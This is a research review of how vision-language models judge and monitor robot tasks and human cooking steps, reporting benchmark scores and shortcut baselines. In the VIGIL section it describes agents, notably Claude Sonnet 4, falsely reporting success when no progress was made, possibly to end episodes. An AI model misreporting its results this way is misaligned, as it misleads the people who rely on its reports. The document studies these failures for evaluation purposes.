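The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both policies, but Guan and colleagues found a case where the rates differed. They trained their cube-placing policy only on successes confirmed by the simulator, which raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Attempts ending with the cube still in the gripper fell from 15.9% to 1.8% of all attempts. But Qwen3.8-27B accepted 50.0% of those that remained, compared with 31.1% before this training, because a larger share of them ended with the cube below the tray's rim. Undetected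 failures still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. A judge may therefore miss a higher proportion of a skilled robot's failures than of a clumsy one's.

### One source, many sources and newer models

*WorldGym* (2025), a system for testing policies in generated video, reports a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o, according to Navasardyan and colleagues. The labels in that check all came from recordings connected with Google's RT-1 robot policy. In FailBench, GPT-4o averaged 0.69, with scores ranging from 0.54 on assembly to 0.85 on RoboFAC's recordings. Both results can be correct, but the first is weak evidence about robots, cameras or tasks that the check didn't include. WorldGym also used GPT-4o on generated videos, which may differ from real recordings in ways the check couldn't measure.

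FailBench includes none of the strongest models of autumn 2026. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several of them on three sets of recordings. The first set comes from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's sources, and shows low-cost SO-101 arms. The second combines eight settings whose robots, laboratories or camera positions differ from those in the first. The third consists of videos that users had published, which one person labelled as successes or failures. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first two sets and plain accuracy for the third.

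| Judge | SO-101 arms (268 attempts) | Other laboratories and robots (459) | Clear public videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 0.78 | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.79 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 92.6% |
| RoboJev-27B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 93.3% |

The newer general models did very well on two of the sets and no better than FailBench's leader on the other. That comparison is loose because the attempts differ and the four general models received only four frames from one camera. RoboJev-27B, the specialist model that Chen trained, received ten frames and sometimes final pictures from other cameras. When given only the last frame, it was much worse at telling successes from failures in the other laboratories' attempts, so having only four frames may have handicapped the general models. Chen worked alone and examined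 the test sets while developing RoboJev-27B, which could favour that model.

In FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma-4-31B 0.78 on ArmnetBench, far below the 0.92 to 0.93 of the newer models. Some of that difference probably reflects progress in the models, but Chen's set may also have been easier to judge. Chen drew on all seven of the benchmark's policies, while Navasardyan and colleagues used only attempts by the most successful one, whose failures may be harder to see.

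The general models also differed in calibration. On recordings from the other laboratories, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both ranked successes above failures about 86% of the time, but Opus scored four points lower in balanced accuracy because the fixed 50% cut-off suited its probabilities less well. A team with some labelled recordings of its own robot could choose a better cut-off.

RoboJev-27B shows the same pattern as FailBench's specialists. On the SO-101 arms, additional training raised its balanced accuracy from 0.88 to 0.95. On the other laboratories and robots, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the model it started from.

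The high scores on public videos apply only to clear cases. In 65 of the 200 videos reviewed, the person labelling them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. A judge that must answer yes or no will still give a verdict on those videos.

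## Reports made while a robot is acting

While a robot is working, it may be too early for anyone to tell whether the attempt will succeed. A gripper above a cup can look the same just before a clean grasp and just before a miss. Before counting any answer as a missed fault, a tester has to decide whether to ask for the current state of the task ("The cup is still on the table"), which is the same in both cases, or a forecast ("The robot is going to miss").

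Answers also arrive late. Suppose a robot knocks a cup behind a box, and its arm hides the empty spot for four seconds. A monitoring model runs a check every five seconds and takes 14 seconds to answer.

delay = time until the fault is visible + wait for the next check + time to answer

In the worst case, the warning comes 23 seconds after the accident. The 14 seconds are GPT-4o's mean response time in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives rough figures of 5 to 15 seconds for a turn with one or two images, and typically 15 to 60 seconds when Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 reasons at length first.

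A model that controls the robot itself can also answer wrongly because of its own earlier text. If it has just sent the command to open the fridge, the conversation contains that command, so an open fridge is the expected result even if the next picture shows a closed one.

### Reaching a goal and reporting it

Most tests of robot agents record only whether the task got done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores the agent's final report separately. The agent works in a simulated house. At each step it receives one first-person picture and can move, look up or down, act on the object at a chosen pixel, or submit a report, which ends the episode. It keeps up to 20 turns of text but no earlier pictures, and it gets no feedback on whether an action worked. A program compares the status in the report, such as "success", "fail" or "open", with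 the simulator's hidden state.

W = 1 if the goal holds at the end of the episode

B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent's report matches the hidden state

An agent that switches on a lamp and then wanders until it runs out of steps gets W = 1 and B = 0. The 1,000 episodes cover eight kinds of task, from clicking on a visible object to moving an obstacle out of the way. The table gives percentages for the ten models the study analyses most closely. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

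| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | No report after reaching the goal | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 0.7 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 15.4 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 10.7 | 46 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 4.2 | 57 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 50.4 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 55 |
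| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7 | 26.4 | 6.8 | 62 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 1.4 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 81 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao earned full credit more than twice as often. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it used up its steps without submitting a report, mostly because it kept moving around. If a program had submitted "success" at the end of every InternVL episode, without using any images, InternVL's B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%.

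Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, submitted a report in 92% of the episodes in which it had not reached the goal, and falsely claimed success 650 times. In 88% of those cases, the simulator had recorded no progress, not even movement towards the object. That share ranged from 65% to 88% across the ten models. These errors differ from the near misses that mislead judges of finished recordings, such as a peg a few millimetres short of its hole. The study suggests that the model may misjudge the state or may use the report to end the episode, but its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

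Other models reported more selectively. Qwen3.6-27B submitted a report in 85% of the episodes where it reached the goal and 33% of those where it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 99% and 57%.

The models rarely admitted failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the goal in 423 episodes and claimed success in 225 of them. Based on the published rates, it correctly reported failure in only about six. GPT-5.4 did so in roughly 108 of its 708 failed episodes. These reports do not count toward B, which requires W = 1, although a person relying on the robot would want them.

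The B score also penalises true statements that use the wrong vocabulary. RoboBrain2.5-4B, one of ten further models in the comparison, scored zero on reading an object's state because it answered only "success" or "fail" where the test expected "open", "closed", "on" or "off". Something similar may have happened to GPT-5.4, which would get no credit for truthfully reporting "open" after opening a fridge. It reached the goal in 13 of the 125 episodes that involved walking up to an object and using it, but got credit for only one. Across the whole test, it reached the goal without reporting a status in only four episodes, so it must have submitted a status other than "success" in at least eight of the 12 uncredited episodes.

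The state-reading task is the closest of the eight to a question about a pump. The object starts in view, and the agent only has to report its state. When the object's state was observable at the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 62%. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. In one episode, Doubao reported that a closed microwave was open. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave, walked forward and correctly reported "closed", but the scorer rejected the report, evidently because the microwave was no longer observable.

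The standard prompt warned agents not to report success just because a scene looked plausible. Removing the warning changed B by at most 4.8 points in any of 20 open-model configurations, so this kind of wording had little effect. All the tests used one simulator, and most of the models have newer successors.

### What feedback on actions changed

A physical robot gets readings of its own joints, gripper and forces (proprioception). To imitate a small part of this, Chen and colleagues reran the ten VIGIL agents with two yes-or-no signals added after each action, one for whether the object was too far away to use and one for whether something had blocked the robot's path. Neither signal indicates whether the agent has reached the goal. The table shows the changes in percentage points for six of the models.

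| Model | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The study's explanation is that the first three models and Qwen3.5-27B already tended to report success when they had achieved it, and mainly had trouble achieving it. Once the signals kept them from pushing against walls or reaching for distant objects, they achieved more goals and reported them. The other models' reports weren't linked to the actual state in this way, so better movement didn't help.

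This is only partly convincing, because most of the models whose reporting barely improved also reached few additional goals and so had little new to report. InternVL is better evidence. The signals cut its blocked moves from about 12 to 7 per episode, but it still didn't report the goals it already reached, which alone would have gained it 22 points. Lost steps therefore can't have been the main reason it failed to report.

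Claude Sonnet 4 may have improved more than its score shows. Its false reports fell by 23 points, while episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points and correct reports of success rose by 0.9. Correct admissions of failure, which B does not count, presumably make up much of the remaining difference.

### Supervising another robot policy

In the Anthropic study, published in July 2026, a language model supervises a robot controller called MolmoAct. MolmoAct is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. At each step of a simulated kitchen task, such as putting a plate on a stove, MolmoAct outputs seven numbers for moving the arm and gripper, which the supervising model can pass on, change or replace.

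A good supervisor should follow a policy that is working and intervene when it isn't. Berman and colleagues tested both conditions with two sets of tasks. The first has 40 standard tasks that MolmoAct handles well. The second has three new tasks in the same kitchens, none of which MolmoAct completed in trials on its own.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 followed the policy about as often in both sets of tasks, whether or not it was succeeding. GPT-5.4 also followed it fairly closely on the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less on those tasks, and the study concludes that they were better at detecting a failing policy, even when they couldn't correct it. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 completed a few of the new tasks, and only Claude Mythos Preview completed a substantial share.

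The measure is indirect because the models acted on the proposals rather than reporting on them. The study counts a step as followed only if the model leaves all seven numbers unchanged, so a tiny correction counts the same as a complete rejection. Each model had only 36 trials on the new tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

On the standard tasks, every supervised system did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. The equivalent error for a monitor is a false alarm that makes the robot abandon a sound attempt.

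Other tests in the study show more directly what the models recognise. In one, a simulated four-legged robot makes an incomplete turn, and the model has to notice this in the next picture and correct it. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6. In another, invisible walls block the direct route to a goal, so the model has to work out that its commands aren't producing movement. Opus 4.7 scored 3% on this test and Opus 4.6 scored 15%, so newer models don't improve at every kind of self-monitoring.

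Much of the difficulty is getting positions from the picture. When Mythos Preview moved the arm without MolmoAct, it completed 6% of a ten-task set with ordinary pictures. It completed 32% when it could move a cursor across the picture to get the name and distance of the object underneath. Older Claude models did better when another model's written description replaced the picture, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests that the picture gave them useful details missing from the description.

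The researchers also did a few runs with a real Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot. Older models sometimes walked away from a table while reporting that they were getting closer to it. In an office corridor, models concluded that they had turned a corner when they hadn't, and none completed the loop. Opus 4.6 identified a small trash can ahead but reported that it was out of the way because it appeared left of a crosshair drawn on the picture. The robot walked into the can and dragged it for a couple of metres before people stopped it. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised the target table in a glass door and sent the robot towards the reflection. In these last two cases, the model identified the object correctly but was wrong about what mattered for the robot's next step.

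### Sentinel and the clock

Sentinel, the 2024 system by Agia and colleagues, was an early attempt to use a vision-language model as a live monitor of a robot policy. It uses two detectors. The fast one samples many possible next movements from the policy at each step and compares them with those from the previous step. If the policy's plans keep changing, the robot is probably failing. This detector misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, so a vision-language model also receives the video so far and judges whether the task is progressing.

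On a simulated task in which two robots close a box, GPT-4o caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms on 9% of successful attempts. The fast detector caught 99% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Together they caught every failure, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13% because an alarm from either detector counts. That is close to the rate of about 14% expected if their false alarms were independent. In tests that mostly involved steady but wrong behaviour, the fast detector caught only 44% of failures and the pair caught 93%.

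When a real robot pushed a chair, GPT-4o detected nine of ten failures and raised no false alarms in ten successes. The two detectors together caught all ten failures, with one false alarm. GPT-4o's mean detection time was 12.9 seconds, shorter than its mean response time of 14.0 seconds, so the published detection times apparently exclude the wait for a response. If so, a person watching would have received the warning about 27 seconds into the task on average.

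The prompt also gives GPT-4o the elapsed time and the time limit, since a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike. This helps, but it also lets the model answer from the elapsed time alone. A version given a single picture instead of video flagged every box-closing attempt as a failure, including the successful ones. Its mean detection time was 23.20 seconds for both ordinary boxes and boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The video version averaged about 21 seconds, so the monitor must have run some checks before 23.2 seconds. If the picture version had the same schedule and time information, it passed every attempt at first and then failed them all at one fixed moment, whatever the picture showed.

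A model can detect that time is nearly up even when it can't detect whether the box is shut. Chen's timer for cooking videos worked the same way. To separate judging the box from tracking the time, a tester can ask both "Is the box closed?" and "Is the robot failing?", then change only the stated time limit. The answer about failure may reasonably change, because a late robot may be failing by definition, but the answer about the box should stay the same.

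### One flagged frame

The 2026 paper *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* by Park, Li and colleagues uses a vision-language monitor as a baseline for a much smaller detector. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B receives recent frames and the instruction, and answers whether the last frame shows the robot in a failure state. A single "yes" marks the whole attempt as a failure. On simulated household tasks, this monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.712 and took 2.3 seconds per step. The small detector reached 0.843 and took about a thousandth of a second per step.

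Under the single-"yes" rule, even occasional errors can cause a model to flag many successful attempts. With 50 independent checks per attempt, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of at most 0.21% per check to leave 90% of successful attempts unflagged. Requiring two or three "yes" answers in a row would reduce false alarms but delay warnings, and the comparison doesn't include such a version.

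The small detector doesn't receive the frames at all. It reads the policy's internal activations, the numbers the policy computes on the way to its next movement, and turns them into a failure score at each step. Park and colleagues trained it on 210 attempts labelled only as successes or failures, with no indication of when anything went wrong. Training pushes the scores towards two conditions:

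highest score in a failed attempt > highest score in a successful attempt

mean score after the sharpest rise > mean score before it, within a failed attempt

The first condition lets the detector find by itself the moment that reveals each failure. The second keeps the score high afterwards. The detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that varies over the course of the task and is set from the scores of other successful attempts.

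The paper's comparison doesn't establish its conclusion that the policy's activations contain more information about failure than the images alone. The detector was trained on labelled failures and had a calibrated threshold, while Qwen3-VL-8B had only a prompt and the single-"yes" rule. The detector is clearly faster. The published accuracies also allow for many false alarms, since they average three settings designed to keep false alarms below 15%, 20% and 25% of successful attempts.

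Whether any of this gives early warning is a separate matter. Agia's 2026 dissertation, which includes Sentinel, describes such monitors as detecting "impending failures", but the 2024 paper explains that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur and not to predict them. For the small detector, the published scores allow an estimate. Its time-weighted accuracy gives less credit the later an alarm comes:

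time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (credit for failures + share of successes passed)

In time-weighted accuracy, each detected failure earns one minus the fraction of the attempt that had already passed, and this credit is averaged over all failures. With the OpenVLA policy on familiar tasks, balanced accuracy was 0.852 and time-weighted accuracy was 0.660. The gap implies that alarms on real failures came, on average, between 38% and 55% of the way through the attempt. Failures began at about 40%, according to annotations that GPT-5.2 made from the complete videos, so the average alarm came at about the time the failure began or somewhat later. That may be soon enough to recover a dropped carrot, but a warning of an unsafe situation has to arrive before the harm, and this measure doesn't test for that.

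The annotations seem usable. Four researchers agreed with 90.7% of GPT-5.2's start times, although they saw its answer before judging, which makes agreement more likely. GPT-5.2 also had the whole recording, including the outcome, and locating a failure in hindsight is much easier than recognising it live.

### Placing an object that isn't there

Suppose a gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a cup. The arm rises and moves over a tray, and the gripper opens. These are the normal movements for placing a cup, but the gripper was empty throughout. This kind of error, in which the policy behaves as if the task were in a different state from its actual one, is called state hallucination.

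If the gripper closes without catching the cup and the arm carries on with the task, a detector of erratic movement will probably miss the failure, because the movements are smooth and consistent. A vision-language model may miss it too. An arm that rises after its gripper closes is usually carrying something, so the motion suggests a successful grasp, and the gripper's jaws may hide the gap between them. If the model then reports "the robot placed the cup on the tray", the report contains a hallucinated event and a false success. The clearest evidence of the failure is that the cup is still where it was.

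It is unclear whether the policy's network registers the empty gripper and moves on anyway, or never registers it. Park and colleagues showed that a small detector can often use the policy's activations to tell failing attempts from successful ones, even though the policy doesn't stop or correct the error. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's activations and its answers about moving shapes.

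But the detector learned from whole attempts, and recordings of failures often include later signs of trouble. In one, the robot misses a can of soup and stops moving. In another, it lets a coffee pot slip and drifts away. The detector could be responding to the stall or the drift rather than the failed grasp. A more specific test would be to train a linear probe on the network's activations to predict whether the gripper holds an object, then try it on pairs of recordings in which a full and an empty gripper follow the same path. Above-chance predictions just after the gripper closes would show that the activations contain this information. Attention weights would be weaker evidence, because a network can attend to the gripper's pixels and still produce the usual next movement.

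A similar probe could estimate progress, for example whether the robot is reaching, carrying or placing. It would need the same control, because the stages in ordinary recordings come in the same order and at similar times, so a probe could score well by tracking elapsed time or the arm's position.

### Black and frozen feeds

Ordinary software can detect a black picture from its brightness. This check is worth doing because Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely recognised a black video in the REVEAL tests. A frozen feed is harder to detect because every frame is a genuine picture of the bench. If the last frame shows a pump with its power light on, a model that receives that frame for ten minutes has the same evidence as it would if the camera were working and the pump hadn't moved. Its report that nothing has changed would be accurate about the frames but could be wrong about the bench.

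Timestamps can make this worse. If the software adds the time when it sends a frame instead of when the camera captured it, an old picture arrives with a new time, and the model has no sign that anything is wrong.

If an agent commands a step forward and the next picture from its onboard camera is the same, then something blocked the robot, the command failed, or the feed has frozen. The VIGIL agents could hardly make this comparison, because they received only the current picture and kept no earlier ones. The signal for a blocked path removed some of the doubt, and nine of the ten models then ran into obstacles less often. A fixed camera across the room allows a similar check only while the moving arm is in its view.

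Finishing a task also does not prove that the camera was working. One of the navigation tests by Berman and colleagues uses no camera. The model receives a map of an L-shaped hallway and has to submit every movement command in advance. Models generally did badly at first, but all improved after a few practice runs, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after twenty practice runs. On a short and familiar job, a robot could therefore lose its camera feed halfway, complete the movements from memory and report success, perhaps correctly.

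A frozen feed is fairly easy to detect. Because of sensor noise, two raw frames from a live camera are almost never identical, so software can raise an alarm when several frames in a row match pixel for pixel. Heavy compression can erase the noise and make a live feed of a still scene look frozen. A running clock or a blinking light in a corner of the view avoids that problem, provided the software checks it directly instead of relying on the model to notice that it has stopped.

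## Assistants that watch a person follow instructions

An assistant that uses a head-mounted camera to watch a person follow a recipe has only the video and the written instructions, whereas software monitoring a robot can also compare the video with a record of the robot's commands. If the current step is to add a quarter teaspoon of salt to a bowl, the assistant has to decide every few seconds whether the person has finished and whether they have made a mistake. If it confirms too early, the person moves on before finishing the step. A false alarm interrupts work that was going well, and after a few of them the person may ignore a real warning.

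### Two questions every five seconds

Bhattacharyya and colleagues built two widely used tests of this task. The Qualcomm Interactive Cooking dataset (2025) adds timed instructions and feedback to CaptainCook4D, a collection of first-person cooking videos that include mistakes. For Ego-MC-Bench (2026), a human coach gave feedback while the person worked.

In the version of both tests that Chen used, the model receives the instruction for the current step and up to two minutes of frames since that step began. Every five seconds, the software prompts the model to judge whether the step is complete. If the answer is no, the software prompts it to judge whether the person has made a mistake. The next instruction comes only after the model confirms that the current step is complete.

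completion accuracy = mistake-free steps confirmed on time, with no alarm ÷ all mistake-free steps

"On time" means within 15 seconds of the annotated end of the step. A separate mistake F1 measures the alarms, with the same 15-second allowance around each annotated mistake. Raising more alarms can lower completion accuracy, because a single false alarm cancels the credit for a step. A model that Chen trained in the ordinary way on the cooking data never raised an alarm. Its completion accuracy was 52.1%, higher than that of most models in the study, but its mistake F1 was zero.

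The mistake F1 depends only on when the alarm comes, so a warning about a spill can get credit even if the mistake was using too much salt. Chen compared 25 credited alarms from one of his models with the annotations. Nine matched the annotated mistake, three matched part of it, and 13 were about a different mistake.

Published scores are low. On Ego-MC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash had a completion accuracy of 32.7% and a mistake F1 of 0.18. The best published F1 on that benchmark, 0.27, came from a small Qwen model that Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on about 25,000 synthetic examples mixed with real recordings. On the main part of the cooking dataset, which has 109 test videos, the winner of a 2026 challenge combined two proprietary models and reached a completion accuracy of 56.2% and a mistake F1 of 0.31. Chen worked mostly with a harder part, Advanced Planning. All of its 36 test videos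 depart from the plan, and 236 of their 474 steps contain a mistake.

### GuideMe and the decision to speak

In *GuideMe*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the task beyond cooking. They took 2,458 videos (223.7 hours) from four existing collections that also cover handling objects, household tasks and fitness. They used a language model to turn the existing labels for actions and mistakes into 47,775 timed assistant messages. Each message gives the next instruction, confirms a finished action, or points out an error and how to fix it. The test set has 473 videos.

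At each test moment, a model receives the last 60 seconds of video and the earlier reference messages. It outputs either a message or the word "Silent". By design, a reference message is due at half of the test moments. The others are silent moments at least five seconds from any message.

The main score gives 100 points for correct silence and none for a false alarm or a missed message. If the model speaks when a message is due, another language model rates the content, and the rating counts on a scale of 0 to 100. A separate measure pairs the model's messages with reference messages that are close in both meaning and time:

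cost of a pair = (1 − similarity of the texts) + (1 − exp(−σ × time difference²))

The constant σ controls how quickly the penalty rises as the messages move apart. Liu and colleagues find the pairing with the lowest penalty and add up its text similarities, so a partly correct message gets partial credit. They divide the sum by the number of messages the model produced to get soft precision, and by the number in the reference to get soft recall.

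The table uses rates that Chen recalculated from the published results. Balanced accuracy here is the average of how often the model spoke when a message was due and how often it stayed quiet when none was due.

| Model | Spoke when a message was due | Spoke when silence was due | Balanced accuracy | GuideMe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.4% | 18.3% | 0.58 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.4% | 52.1% | 0.57 | 44.8 |
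| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 87.9% | 79.8% | 0.54 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on GuideMe | 63.1% | 55.7% | 0.54 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 83.1% | 0.53 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.0% | 69.5% | 0.50 | 38.9 |
| MMDuet2 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 41.8 |
| A program that never speaks | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 43.7 |

GPT-5.2 spoke about as often when it should have been silent as when a message was due. A program that never speaks matches or beats 11 of the 13 published scores. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 35% of the moments when a message was due. Liu and colleagues conclude that it misses 22% of the needed messages, but that figure is a share of all test moments, including those when no message was due.

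Messages about errors were harder than routine instructions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 on instructions, 20.2 on pointing out errors and 23.1 on corrections. Some of the gap may come from the reference messages, which a language model wrote from labels. In one example, the reference message tells a person about to add salt to use a clean, dry spoon, but it isn't obvious what in the picture should have prompted that warning.

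Two further experiments, on 100 of the videos, bring the test closer to live use. In the first, the software queried Doubao-Seed-1.8 every second. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 90.3 because silence is correct at nearly every second of a video, but it spoke at only about 27% of the moments when a message was due. In the second, the model received its own earlier messages instead of the reference ones. Its soft F1 fell from 36.9 to 20.0, and missed messages rose from 6.1% to 50.9% of test moments. A live assistant always works from its own history, so the standard GuideMe scores are probably too favourable.

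### The video-blind frontier

Chen's timer raises an alarm and confirms a step at fixed times. It scored a mistake F1 of 0.373 on Ego-MC-Bench, above the best published score of 0.27, but confirmed no step on time. His preprint, *Speak When You See It*, therefore compares models with a range of programs that never receive the video frames.

These video-blind programs can use the elapsed time, the number and wording of the step, and statistics from the training recordings. Some confirm after a fixed delay. Others wait for a multiple of the time the same instruction usually takes, or raise alarms only for instructions that people often get wrong. Chen also trained a statistical model on the same information to predict how long each step would last and how likely a mistake was.

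Each program has a completion accuracy and a mistake F1, so it can be plotted as a point. The video-blind frontier is the outer edge of these points, including the combinations that someone could reach by using one program on some steps and another on the rest. A model's margin is its distance above that edge:

margin = model's mistake F1 − best video-blind F1 at the same or higher completion accuracy

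Qwen3.8-Max, tested zero-shot (without training on the task), had a completion accuracy of 37.9% and an F1 of 0.324 on Ego-MC-Bench. The best video-blind F1 at that accuracy or higher was about 0.299, which gives Qwen3.8-Max a margin of +0.025. It was the only zero-shot model beyond the video-blind frontier on either benchmark. All twelve zero-shot models that Chen ran on the cooking dataset, including Qwen3.8-Max, fell inside the frontier, as did all 18 published results he examined on Ego-MC-Bench.

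Chen chose the best video-blind programs using the test set itself, which gives them an advantage. The advantage seems small for the timer, which still reached 0.361 when he chose its two delays using other recordings. A more serious limitation is that the programs, like the models, are given the true start time of every step. In a version Chen ran without those start times, the video-blind programs did badly because each mistimed confirmation threw off the next step.

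A model inside the frontier may still be using the video but deciding badly when to speak.

### Why a timer scores well

Elapsed time barely predicts the right answer at a single check. Chen measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen check where the answer is "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen one where it is "no". Ranking the checks by elapsed time gave an AUROC of about 0.52 for both questions on the cooking dataset, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

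The timer does well because it speaks only once or twice per step and doesn't have to be right at every check. The accepted windows around annotated events cover 20.6% of the running time in the cooking test and 28.9% in Ego-MC-Bench. If the timer raised one alarm in each of Ego-MC-Bench's 562 steps, an F1 of 0.373 would mean that about 179 of those alarms fell close enough to one of the 397 annotated mistakes to count.

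The annotations in the cooking dataset help too, because 91% of the mistake feedback is marked exactly at the end of a step. Recipes also repeat between training and test, so a program can learn how long an instruction usually takes. Dividing elapsed time by that usual duration raised the AUROC for completion to 0.61. Neither advantage exists on Ego-MC-Bench, where only 4% of the feedback comes at the end of a step and only two instructions also occur in the training recordings.

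In Ego-MC-Bench, 27 of the 264 mistake-free steps have the same annotated start and end, so a model gets credit for any confirmation in the first 15 seconds. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small zero-shot model, confirmed about 38 steps on time, and 12 of them were these steps.

Chen then checked how much the timing of an alarm matters within a step. He kept each model's alarms in the same steps but moved them to random checks. The trained models' F1 changed by only about 0.03, while zero-shot Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 0.215 to 0.271. F1 therefore depends mostly on choosing the right steps for an alarm, and a model that warns someone before the salt goes in scores little better than one that warns them afterwards.

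GuideMe has a similar weakness. Its silent test moments are all at least five seconds from any reference message, so if the previous message is less than five seconds old, another must be due. The model receives the earlier messages with their times, so a program given the same input could apply this rule without any video. Chen's figures imply that such a program could catch about a third of the due messages with no false alarms.

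### Training on pairs with equal elapsed time

Chen's remedy, evidence-contrastive training, uses examples in which elapsed time doesn't predict the correct answer. Each example is one check from the benchmark, with the frames since the step began, the usual question and the correct answer.

The "yes" examples come from the end of a step or an annotated mistake, or from 5 or 10 seconds after either. For each one, the software looks in the same recording for a "no" example from a different step that had been running for the same length of time. If the "yes" example is a finished step, the "no" step must have at least 20 seconds left. If it is a mistake, the "no" step must be free of mistakes and have at least 15 seconds left.

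In one such pair from the test recordings, each check comes 20.5 seconds into its step. One step has just ended and the other has 87 seconds to go. The kitchen, the person, the camera and the elapsed time are the same, so a model has to use the instruction or the actions in the video to tell the checks apart. Zero-shot Qwen3-VL-2B gave "yes, it's complete" a probability of 0.28 for the finished step and 0.82 for the unfinished one. After training, the probabilities averaged 0.69 and 0.20.

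The 209 training videos yielded 4,068 paired "no" examples for 4,563 completion examples, and 1,159 for 1,938 mistake examples. Chen added ordinary moments at which the model should say nothing, which brought the total to about 18,400 examples. He used no synthetic videos, and trained Qwen3-VL-2B for about 15 hours on one graphics processor. He trained four copies with different random starting conditions, and a comparison version without the paired "no" examples.

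| Model | Cooking: completion accuracy | Cooking: mistake F1 | Margin | Ego-MC-Bench: completion accuracy | Ego-MC-Bench: mistake F1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, zero-shot | 10.5% | 0.146 | −0.207 | 14.4% | 0.215 | −0.172 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, zero-shot | 18.1% | 0.203 | −0.150 | 34.5% | 0.239 | −0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, zero-shot | 23.9% | 0.189 | −0.143 | 37.9% | 0.324 | +0.025 |
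| Trained without paired examples | 26.5% | 0.256 | −0.08 to −0.05 | 48.3% | 0.337 | +0.14 |
| Trained with paired examples | 40.8% | 0.247 | +0.01 to +0.06 | 59.0% | 0.246 | +0.17 to +0.28 |

All four copies passed the frontier on both benchmarks, although Chen trained them only on the cooking dataset. Most of the gain in completion accuracy came from fewer false alarms. When Chen combined the comparison version's judgements about completion with the paired version's judgements about mistakes, completion accuracy on the cooking test rose from the comparison version's 31.1% to 40.8%, close to the paired version's 42.0% under the same settings.

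The quieter model also catches fewer mistakes. On Ego-MC-Bench, the paired examples lowered the mistake F1 from 0.337 to 0.246 because the model raised alarms in about half as many steps. But a larger share of those alarms was correct (43%, up from 33%).

Exact matching of elapsed time may not be necessary. When Chen took the "no" examples from random moments of the same steps, the two models he trained also passed the frontier on both benchmarks. Within one recording, elapsed time distinguished these random examples from the "yes" examples almost as poorly as it did the matched ones. The benefit seems to come from adding "no" examples from the same recording.

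### Tests of whether the decisions follow the video

A better-tuned timer would also score higher, so Chen built 931 test pairs the same way as the training pairs and measured how often a model gave "yes" a higher probability for the correct member of a pair than for the other.

| Method | Completion pairs | Mistake pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Usual duration of the instruction | 0.65 | 0.54 |
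| Qwen3-VL-2B, zero-shot | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Trained without paired examples | 0.87–0.90 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Trained with paired examples | 0.90–0.92 | 0.75–0.77 |

The completion results are strong evidence that the model uses the video, because two models that Chen trained in the same way on black frames scored only 0.62 to 0.64 on these pairs. But the model did almost as well when trained without paired examples, so ordinary training on the benchmark's questions is enough to teach a model to recognise a finished step.

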